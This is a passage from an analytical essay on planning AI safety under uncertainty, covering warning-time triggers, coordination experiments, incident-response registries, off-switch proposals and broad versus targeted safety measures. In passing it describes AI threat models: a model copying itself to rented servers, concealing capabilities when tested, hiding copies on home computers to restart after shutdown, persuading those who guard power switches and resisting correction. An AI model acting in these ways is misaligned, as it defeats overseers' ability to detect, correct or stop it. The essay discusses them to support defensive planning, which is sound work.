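In *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude", noting that the existing barrier opened 31 years after the flood of 1953. If its successor took as long after a decision in 2040, it would open in 2071, a year late. The agency replies that a decision by 2040 leaves enough time.

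The record so far is encouraging because people carried out the reviews, found problems and brought deadlines forward. But they have not yet had to make the most expensive decision, which is the plan's hardest contingent step.

### Rosenhead's index

Planners who want to keep options open can measure how many a first step leaves. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered investments spread over several years, where the scheme that looks best at the start may turn out badly before it is complete. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta developed the idea in *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions*, which appeared in the Journal of the Operational Research Society (1972). They defined the robustness of a first decision d as

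r(d) = acceptable end states still reachable after d / all acceptable end states

Suppose a developer identifies eight acceptable arrangements for a model in five years, ranging from free publication to complete withdrawal. If it first offers the model only through its own servers, it can still reach six of them, so the index is 6/8, or 0.75. If it publishes the weights instead, it can't recall the copies and can reach only two, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25.

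This partly answers Croy's objection that people want desirable options rather than more options, because the index counts only acceptable end states. But planners still have to predict which end states will be acceptable, and they can change the score by splitting one arrangement into two similar ones.

A bigger problem for plans that rely on later oversight is that the index is calculated as if somebody will always be able to make the next choice. If the chance of this is only one in three, offering the model through the developer's servers leaves, on average, 0.75 × 1/3, or a quarter, of the acceptable end states within reach. Publication leaves the same share if the two end states reachable after it need no further decision.

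### Whether the warning comes early enough

A trigger is useful only if

warning time > detection time + decision time + action time

Warning time is the period between a signpost reaching its trigger and the harm occurring. Suppose a dangerous capability passes its trigger six months before somebody uses it to cause serious damage. The developer tests for it every three months, so it may not notice for three months. Executives and regulators then spend two months deciding what to do, and engineers need four more to build and install safeguards. The response can therefore take nine months, three more than the warning time, even if the trigger was sensible and everyone did their job.

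The developer can fix this by responding faster. If it tests every month, agrees on the decision procedure beforehand and keeps most of the safeguards ready, the three stages might take one, one and two months. The response would then arrive two months before the harm.

Planners should also consider how much the warning time might vary. If it is equally likely to be any length from three to nine months, the average is still six months, but a response that takes four months will be in time in only 83% of cases, and one that takes six months in half of them.

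The other fix is to set the trigger lower. If the capability doubles every four months, a nine-month response requires a trigger at no more than 21% of the dangerous level, while a four-month response allows one at 50%. If the doubling time falls to two months, those figures drop to 4% and 25%. A developer with a trigger at 4% would have to respond to many harmless models. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, so a very early trigger may not stay in place long enough to be useful.

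Noisy signals slow detection further. Haasnoot and colleagues note that peak river flows vary so much naturally that it is hard to tell from a short period of measurements whether climate change is affecting them. Sea level and land use change more gradually and are easier to track. Where planners have a choice, they should prefer steadier signposts like these, even if they are less directly related to the harm.

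### When several parties must act

Decisions that depend on several parties take longer and may never be made. This is true even on the Thames, where the Environment Agency is responsible for only 12% of more than 3,000 flood defences, according to its *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*. In AI, the parties may also be rivals, each of which would gain if only the others slowed down.

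*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how such groups behave when they face a shared catastrophe. The experiment divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the common good, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

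When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. When they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other reduced its chance only to 93%. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, averaging 166 chips instead of 152, but bought only about half as many, 77 instead of 151.

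Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided the loss. So people can cooperate without knowing how bad a catastrophe would be, provided they know what would cause it.

Game theory predicts roughly how uncertain the threshold can be before a player does better by withholding a chip. Withholding a €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have returned €0.05. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of R chips, and the group was about to buy just enough to be safe, withholding one chip adds a 1/R chance of losing €15. Buying the chip is therefore worthwhile only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so R can be at most 15.8.

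Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
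| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation collapse, as the theory predicted. (The results for the narrowest and widest conditions match those of the 2012 study so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so the two studies are not independent confirmation of each other.)

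Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, and expert estimates differ widely. The experiments suggest that fear of crossing an unknown line will not by itself make competing developers hold back, even if they all announce that they intend to. But the players were students who competed for small sums and could not punish each other, whereas AI companies deal with each other repeatedly and governments can impose penalties.

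Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of that kind. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not take part, so each country had a reason to join whatever the others believed about the danger. For AI, a regulator could impose a large penalty for crossing a threshold that everyone can observe, such as an amount of computing power. Companies would know where the threshold was, though it might be set at the wrong level.

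Better warnings could also help by reducing uncertainty enough for cooperation to begin. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such warnings tend to arrive late, when few options are left. Even a warning that persuades everyone to act can therefore come too late to meet the timing rule.

### Mengesha's registry of responses

Mengesha writes about what happens after prevention fails. Developers' safety policies cover what each company will do internally, but a serious incident could also involve cloud providers, regulators, and operators of power grids or hospitals. These organizations have no common vocabulary for such incidents and no agreed order for alerting each other, and none of them knows what the others will do. Mengesha calls this the *coordination gap*.

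Older fields have filled similar gaps. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Nuclear agencies use a common scale to classify accidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan that states what would trigger their response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. A basic version would need only the scenarios, some willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans.

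Suppose a model has copied itself to rented computers. The developer's plan relies on the cloud provider closing the accounts within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who reads both would see that they don't work together. Finding this out beforehand could shorten the decision to close the accounts from days to minutes.

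The burdens on participants are considerable. They would have to work through many scenarios, choose measurable triggers and keep their indicators up to date. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, the monitoring becomes periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Companies would also lose some flexibility and might reveal sensitive information, so many filings would have to remain restricted. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest because everyone benefits from better preparation but only a few pay for it.

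Mengesha also identifies several ways the registry could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might influence it to leave out awkward ones. Organisations could file impressive plans that they neither can nor intend to carry out. A full set of plans could also make everyone feel prepared for surprises that none of the plans covers, although practised people and working contacts would still help.

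Mengesha suggests that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitment. This is plausible where the parties already want the same thing, as the developer and the cloud provider probably do, but less so where a response is expensive and rivals gain from it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players could see everyone's pledges, but most still broke their own when the threshold was very uncertain.

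For expensive responses, Mengesha's other proposals matter more. These include rewards for good plans and bonds that participants forfeit if they don't act when their trigger is met. A bond has to be large to work. If a company would earn $1 billion by ignoring a trigger, and there is a 50% chance that anyone could prove the trigger had been met, the bond would have to exceed $2 billion.

### How AI differs from a river

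Flood planners have decades to act, while AI systems can change within weeks. This is a serious disadvantage, but developers can offset much of it by setting triggers earlier, deciding in advance who may stop a system, and building and testing safeguards before they need them. Such preparation is not enough when nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard, because the research may take longer than any trigger allows.

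Unlike a river, a model may recognise that it is being tested and conceal what it can do. Setting a lower trigger for action doesn't help if concealment keeps the measurement below it. Developers can add signposts that a model has less opportunity to distort, such as the computing power used to train it or the number of copies in use, though these are only rough guides to danger. They can also set fixed dates for decisions, just as the choice about the Thames Barrier is due by 2040 even if no gauge gives an alarm. Permission to run a powerful model could expire on a fixed date unless reviewers renewed it, so that a failure to detect danger would not automatically let the model continue. This would sometimes stop a harmless model because the reviewers were busy, and it would still depend on them to recognise a dangerous one.

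Unlike a rising river, AI may weaken the people who plan for it. It may take over their monitoring work until few of them can do it unaided, or earn so much money that their employer becomes reluctant to stop. Giving reviewers independent funding and authority early on, and having them practise without AI assistance, can help. But later leaders can undo these arrangements, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, so they are only a partial remedy unless a law or an outside body protects them.

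The Thames planners have another advantage over AI developers because much of their uncertainty is about when to carry out measures that engineers already understand. The Environment Agency says that changes in sea-level projections may move the deadlines but not the required heights of the defences. AI developers are often unsure which measures would be sufficient, and in those cases an earlier trigger can only give them earlier warning that they have to stop.

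## Which safety measures hold up across futures

Planners who don't know which danger will arrive, or which safeguard would stop it, can still fund measures that would help with many dangers. The usual terms for this choice come from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who distinguished *broad* from *targeted* attempts to improve the distant future in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Broad attempts rely on unforeseeable benefits spreading outwards from a good act, while targeted attempts aim at a more specific effect. Improving education for talented young people is broad, deflecting an asteroid is targeted, and teaching children to look after the future is somewhere in between. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he described the choice as one between addressing particular pivotal challenges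 and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

Beckstead saw reasons both to work on preventing human extinction and to make broad improvements to society. Preventing extinction is worthwhile even for someone who knows very little about what the distant future will be like, and markets, governments and philanthropists have no great incentive to do it. But people can't plan most other lasting improvements. When the framers of the US Constitution met, anyone could see that their decisions might matter for a long time, but it would have been hard to say in advance which measures to press for. Better education, science and political systems could lead to many small improvements that nobody can foresee, though he acknowledged that no one knows how far such benefits spread or how positive they are.

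The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes an illustration from Beckstead, in which someone in 1500 reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to communicate well over long distances. Sketching telephone designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or opposing threats to science would help the people who could eventually build one. In a darker version by the writer Gwern Branwen, an Englishman of 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction spends his life studying the Devil.

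Toby Ord replies that these comparisons may mislead, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so people in 1500 had nothing comparable to work on. He adds that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding, so the next dollar probably does more good in targeted work. The reply is strong for AI, since developers are already building the systems, but a planner who is right that AI is dangerous could still prepare for the wrong failure.

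Planners have to test each measure against the possible futures directly, because a measure's breadth doesn't determine how robust it is. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre is very specific, but it could help against a thief, a malfunction or a hostile system. Better schools are a very broad measure, but they would come too late if powerful AI arrived within five years.

### Two tests of a measure

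In the short 2025 Center on Long-Term Risk paper *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni sets out two tests for a safety measure, crediting the framework to Anni Leskelä. A measure has *outcome robustness* if the change it aims for would do more good than harm. It has *implementation robustness* if it actually produces that change without side effects that might outweigh the benefit. The case for the measure should also not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ways it could backfire.

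In symbols, the effect of a measure in a given future is

effect = a × b + c

where a is how far the action moves the target, b is the value of moving it by one unit, and c is the value of all the side effects. Outcome robustness requires b to be positive in every relevant future. Implementation robustness requires a to be positive, and c not to be so negative that it cancels the gain.

For example, suppose a new audit prevents ten failures a year, each of which would have done one unit of harm. Developers become less careful because they trust the audit, and cause four failures they would otherwise have avoided. The net reduction is six failures, so a is 6 and b is 1. But the paperwork takes staff away from security, and the extra risk of theft adds an expected eight units of harm. The total effect is 6 − 8, or −2. A planner who checked only whether the audit reduced failures, and whether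 fewer failures are good, would have approved it.

DiGiovanni warns about both kinds of side effect in AI safety. Safety work could make companies complacent and so increase the risk that AI disempowers people, or it could increase the risk of extinction from another cause, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. His more controversial example of an unclear outcome is space settlement. He doubts anyone can say whether settlement by humans would be better than settlement by misaligned AI, since each could turn out in so many ways. Someone who shares that doubt will find that few measures pass the outcome test over millions of years. The test is much easier to apply over the next few decades, the period most safety plans cover.

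### Societal resilience

Wildavsky wanted societies to be able to absorb unexpected harm. For AI, that includes harm from the measures people would use to stop a dangerous system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what should happen once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Some losses of control would be accidental. For instance, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money so quickly that it ran out before people could intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt a stock market during a crash. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems rather than let them run. If a system is actively resisting control, people should take increasingly severe steps, from isolating the system to shutting down networks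 and finally power, and somebody has to authorise each step. These steps should stay in place until people have dealt with the system for good, because it might, for instance, have hidden copies of itself on home computers, ready to restart when the networks come back.

Circuit breakers suit a plan that can't count on attentive overseers, because they trip automatically. But people still have to build and maintain them, and decide when it is safe to switch everything back on. Gruetzemacher thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false alarm would do too much damage.

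He distinguishes two uses of resilience. The first is to keep containment possible. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from equipment that people control, and power stations could have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. The second is to make containment bearable by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people will still have food.

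As a made-up example, suppose a national shutdown would do 100 units of harm, and officials see a warning that has a 30% chance of being real. If it is real, doing nothing will do 200 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 60 units, which is less than the harm from a shutdown, so they wait. If food reserves and backup generators had reduced the harm from a shutdown to 40 units, they would have acted on the same warning.

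Food reserves and backup power pass the outcome test about as well as any measure can, because they would also help in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary power failure. Resilience is harder to implement. Gruetzemacher calls it politically tractable, but says it is unclear which organisation could manage the effort to find and close every route to an unrecoverable loss of control, and that many of the measures may do little unless adopted worldwide. His framework leaves out detection. New shutdown controls would also tempt hackers and governments that wanted to silence their opponents, and a country that felt well protected might take more risks with AI.

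### Visibility

Reporting and outside evaluation let people outside a developer learn what its systems can do and what has gone wrong. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two groups with very different expectations about AI, recommends that developers disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors evaluate systems during and at the end of training. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection, legal safe harbours for independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

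Visibility is useful whether AI turns out to be more or less dangerous than people expect. If a company is secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly, outsiders can find out while they still have time to respond. If a feared capability never appears, regulators can relax the rules with some confidence.

However, visibility prevents harm only if someone acts on the findings. If evaluators find 80% of serious problems and somebody acts on half of what they find, 60% of the problems continue. The findings may also be wrong, since models increasingly recognise tests, and developers have so far given embedded evaluators less access than they promised. A clean report from such an evaluation could lead a government or customer to trust a system it would otherwise have restricted. Detailed reports might also help rivals or thieves. These risks are mainly reasons to give evaluators more access and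 confidential ways to report, because less visibility would leave the same problems in place with fewer people aware of them.

### A prepared capacity to halt

The most ambitious of these measures is preparing to stop AI development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this preparation an *Off Switch*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the default result of building superintelligence soon. They want the Off Switch to lead eventually to a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium that might last decades.

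Barnett and Scher compare this with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little government intervention, much as they do today. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the danger from four sources in each scenario.

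| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and favour the scenario they already preferred. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the alternatives, because a Halt assumes that countries have managed to cooperate, and cooperation would make most other plans safer too.

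Each scenario depends on different conditions. The National Project has to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid a war, align its systems and resist a power grab by the people who run it. Barnett and Scher think Light-Touch is unlikely to last because governments will step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. Threat of Sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that rival states can watch each other's projects and sabotage them if necessary. Better security against theft, which most safety plans recommend, could therefore destabilize that scenario.

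The Off Switch is much more robust than the Halt. Using it would be a mistake in a future where AI is fairly safe, but having it would still be valuable as insurance. The capacity to halt could also be useful in the other three scenarios, but only if people build it beforehand. A National Project might discover that its own strategy was too dangerous, and Barnett and Scher want research on how it could recognise this and change course. Companies in a Light-Touch world might agree to stop after a serious accident. Rival states might prefer inspections to sabotage.

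In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The coalition would track advanced AI chips, including finding existing ones, and inspect how people use them. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip did 500 trillion useful operations a second, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the ban threshold in about four years.

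The coalition would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms let people do more with the same computing power. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly four times the computation the agreement would allow. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), a legal training run could produce a similar model after about 15 months.

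An effective halt needs wide participation. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They accept that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make it ineffective.

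Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The agreement would also create some new routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. An Off Switch can be dangerous even if nobody uses it, because a body able to track every advanced chip and forbid research has a great deal of power. Splitting control between several governments would reduce that danger, but it would also make a quick halt harder. If developers expect a halt, they may rush to finish their most dangerous work before it comes.

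### Steps that nobody can undo

Planners can also try to avoid choices that later people could not reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes several ways to do this, but warns that many of its ideas may be misguided or even harmful. One is to make new laws and institutions for advanced AI explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. They could expire after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation has taken place, which would happen sooner if AI progress sped up.

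Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent. Its member countries began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Expiry dates protect people from bad rules, but they also remove good ones. A safety law could lapse because a legislature was deadlocked, even if most of its members wanted to keep it. Permission to do something irreversible should therefore expire unless people renew it, while a protection against irreversible harm should stay in force unless they repeal it.

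Some steps become irreversible gradually, without anyone deciding to take them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. A company might give a system access to its email this year, its payments next year and its servers the year after, each time for a sensible reason. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. This relies less on later oversight than monitoring everything the system does, because a system without access to payments can't misuse them when nobody is watching.

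Planners could apply the same thinking to the pace of development. Forethought suggests slowing the period when AI rapidly improves AI, for example by keeping human decisions essential to the research. This would postpone many irreversible choices at once. But rival countries might each fear that the other would speed up, and a rule that only careful developers obey could let careless ones take the lead. A country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead, but a single country's control of superintelligence could lead to dictatorship, which would be very hard to reverse.

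Keeping options open passes the outcome test when delay does little harm, but not when the harm is irreversible, as it is for a patient who dies before a new treatment arrives. This measure also relies on later people more than any of the others, because its purpose is to leave them a decision.

### Systems that need less correction

Research could directly reduce the need for later oversight by producing systems that behave well when nobody corrects them. In EleutherAI's model, halving the rate at which systems accidentally produced uncooperative successors did more good than doubling the speed of repair, which is a reason to value this research. It includes studying how good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and how to read a system's internal workings well enough to tell whether it has.

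Forethought recommends work on giving AI good values as well as on control and *corrigibility*, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A system with good values would be useful even in futures where human oversight has failed, whereas how well a corrigible system behaves depends on the people correcting it. But if a system's values are slightly wrong and it is sure of them, it might resist people who try to fix them. Corrigibility is a safeguard against that mistake, so giving it up before anyone can reliably check a system's values would be risky.

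The result of the outcome test is less clear here, because well-behaved AI could also be obedient AI. Forethought warns that systems loyal to particular leaders could help them stage a coup. If a few people control the most capable systems, better techniques for making AI do what its owners want could strengthen a tyranny. Researchers can reduce this risk by also working on systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and on ways for outsiders to check for hidden loyalties.

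Nobody knows whether the research will succeed in time. Partial success might do harm if it made developers confident enough to hand over important decisions. Even complete success would leave some danger because, as Stix and colleagues point out, a system with the right goals can still malfunction.

### Comparing the five

Here is how the measures do on both tests, and what each would still require of later people.

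| Measure | Is the result good across futures? | Would the action achieve it? | How it could backfire | What later people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | Yes, but of little use after an unrecoverable failure | Probably for food and power, less certainly for closing every route to takeover | Complacency, or attackers seizing the shutdown controls | Order shutdowns, restart systems and repair damage |
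| Visibility | Yes, in nearly all | Partly, because tests and access are imperfect | False reassurance, leaked secrets | Understand the findings and act on them |
| Capacity to halt | Yes for the capacity, but only sometimes for its use | Only with wide cooperation and good tracking of chips | Concentrated power, a rush before the halt | Decide when to stop and when to resume |
| Avoiding irreversible steps | Yes, where delay is cheap | Yes for one organisation's choices, doubtful in a race | Careless rivals take the lead | Make the decisions that others postponed |
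| Systems that need less correction | Yes, if their owners use them well | Unknown | Obedient AI for a tyrant, premature trust | Check the results and decide whom the systems serve |

All of the measures depend on later human action, although minimal permissions, circuit breakers and well-behaved systems would reduce that dependence. Resilience and visibility help in the widest range of futures. Halting and research on well-behaved systems could matter more in the worst futures, but more things have to go right for them to work.

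### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably transform society through gradual adoption, as electricity and the internet did. Because they don't claim to be certain of this, they want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

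*Diffusion*, the spread of AI through the economy, can itself increase resilience. A bank that uses AI to find weaknesses in its software will be better prepared for criminals who use AI to attack it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Each position could be right about different threats, because a software company can send out a fix within hours but a country can't vaccinate everyone that fast.

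Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic interventions based on fears of uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a government might allow only two or three companies to build powerful models. If the danger of superintelligence never appeared, the restriction would have raised prices, reduced the number of defenders and dangerously concentrated power to give the public protection it didn't need.

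The main objection is that resilience requires a chance to recover. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from war or misuse, but not the loss of control to a superintelligence. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Stix and colleagues call such events "Strict" loss of control, a category that covers outcomes as permanent as human extinction.

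Gruetzemacher's partial answer is to prepare so that fewer failures are unrecoverable. People don't have to outwit a superintelligence if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. For example, a machine stops without power, however clever its software is. This is a good argument for building such defences, but it doesn't show that they would be complete. A superintelligence could try to persuade the people who guard the power switch, and nobody can test the defences against such a system until one exists.

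The disagreement is largely about which futures are realistic. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to create AI that can do virtually everything people can just by scaling up models in the laboratory. They think such AI would need a long period of learning from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. If they are right, societies will have time to recover from failures and learn from them. Resilience alone would be a poor plan if they are wrong. They accept that their framework would have failed if such AI were developed and deployed within the next decade.

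### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published their joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. The three forecasters' median dates for AI at least as capable as top humans at virtually everything were 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Even so, the two groups agreed on eleven points. Five are expectations about AI's progress and importance, and the other six concern what people should do:

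- Developers have not solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have ways to control it that work even if it is.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Transparency, auditing and reporting make AI development safer.
- Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
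- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, though not at any speed.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The authors describe many of these actions as sensible in any possible future. Agreement between people who expect such different futures is better evidence that a measure is robust than either group's opinion alone, because each group had a reason to look for flaws in measures suited to the other's expectations. Visibility has the clearest support, with three of the six points: transparency and auditing, government expertise, and watching for secret, rapid improvement. The list does not include a capacity to halt AI development.

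But the agreement is weaker for the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will help manage AI's effects alongside alignment. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment extremely important. The two sides can therefore recommend the same audit while disagreeing about whether it would be enough. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The list also doesn't include how much each measure is worth spending on, which is often what governments and companies disagree about.

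### The case for a targeted bet

Measures that everyone can accept may be too weak where the danger is greatest. Suppose there is an 80% chance of an ordinary future, in which the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and a 20% chance of a severe one, in which it is 60%. The overall risk is 13.6%. A broad measure that cuts the risk by a tenth in both futures lowers the total by about 1.4 percentage points. A targeted measure that halves the risk in the severe future but does nothing in the ordinary one lowers the total by 6 points, over four times as much.

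The targeted measure would still be about twice as good if the severe future were only 2% likely. So a low probability of the severe future isn't enough reason to favour broad measures.

The calculation assumes that the planner knows what would cause the catastrophe. If the severe future has five equally likely causes and the targeted measure halves the risk from only one of them, it lowers the total risk by 1.2 points, slightly less than the broad measure does. With four causes, it would lower the risk by 1.5 points, more than the broad measure. Beckstead's telephone enthusiast is an extreme case of this uncertainty, because in 1500 there were thousands of designs to try and no way to choose between them. The case for a targeted measure gets stronger as people learn which failures are likely.

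Side effects also matter more for targeted measures. Suppose a measure doubles the risk in the ordinary future, from 2% to 4%, which adds 1.6 points to the overall risk. If it also halves the whole risk in the severe future, it still lowers the overall risk by a net 4.4 points, but if it deals with only one cause out of five, it does more harm than good. A planner considering a targeted measure should therefore have evidence about both the cause and the side effects, and should be most careful about measures that would do harm in the most likely futures.

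### When a portfolio helps

One compromise is to fund several measures at once. This works well when the first money spent on each does more good than later money, when one can fail without making the others fail, and when each can achieve something on a small budget.

Suppose a government has 100 units to spend. The first 40 units spent on resilience would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the next 60 would cut it by only a further 5 percentage points. With less than 60 units, a system for halting AI development would miss too many chips to reduce the risk at all, but with 60 it would halve the risk. Assume the two reductions multiply.

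| Spending on resilience | Spending on the halt | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | About 21% |
| 40 | 60 | 60% |

An equal split is the worst of these choices, and a slightly different split is the best. With a budget of 50 units, the government should put everything into resilience, unless it can get someone else to pay for part of the halting system. Spreading money thinly therefore does the most damage to measures with a high minimum cost, such as tracking the world's AI chips, and the least to measures that people can build piece by piece, such as food reserves or audits.

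Some measures also increase each other's value. Visibility helps people judge when to use an Off Switch, chip tracking makes a halt enforceable, and secure supplies of food and power make leaders less afraid to order one. Other measures conflict. A government that spreads AI as widely as possible will have more trouble tracking it later, and one that concentrates AI in a single national project for safety makes a coup easier. When two measures conflict, funding both may achieve less than choosing one.

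Different organisations can also specialise, so a country may have a balanced portfolio even if none of its organisations does. But each organisation has a reason to choose work that is popular and easy to fund, so nobody may take on the expensive or unpopular measures. Someone has to add up what everyone is doing and check whether each measure has enough support to work, because a half-built Off Switch may be no more useful in an emergency than not having one.

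## When robustness cannot be shown

Planners can compare safety measures only in futures that somebody has thought of. A strategy that does well in all of them is robust only across those futures, and planners miss more futures as the range of possible outcomes grows. Critics find the same weakness in contingent plans, so their argument may also undermine the alternatives to those plans.

Suppose a strategy succeeds in 9 of the 10 futures on a planner's list. If 20 futures are possible, it succeeds in 9 to 19 of them, or 45% to 95%. If 40 are possible, the range is 9 to 39, or 22.5% to 97.5%, and studying the original 10 more closely can't narrow it.

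General measures such as food reserves still have an advantage, because they could help in many disasters that nobody imagined. But a measure can also do unforeseen harm, and testing it against the list doesn't show whether such help or harm is more likely. Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for the inability to tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall.

### Unknown effects that cancel

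The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some cluelessness is harmless. In one of her examples, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. The delay changes which children some of them conceive, and those children and their descendants affect the world for thousands of years. Greaves argues that these effects don't fade, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The actual good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out, just as the average gap between heads and tails grows with more coin tosses, from about 8 after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than not helping her.

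The unknown effects can still cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. If the two stories are equally probable, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, so the benefit to her determines which is better.

This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Critics point out that the principle can contradict itself. The probability that a book from an unfamiliar shelf is red is one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks some restricted version must hold for stories that are exact counterparts.

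### Reasons on both sides

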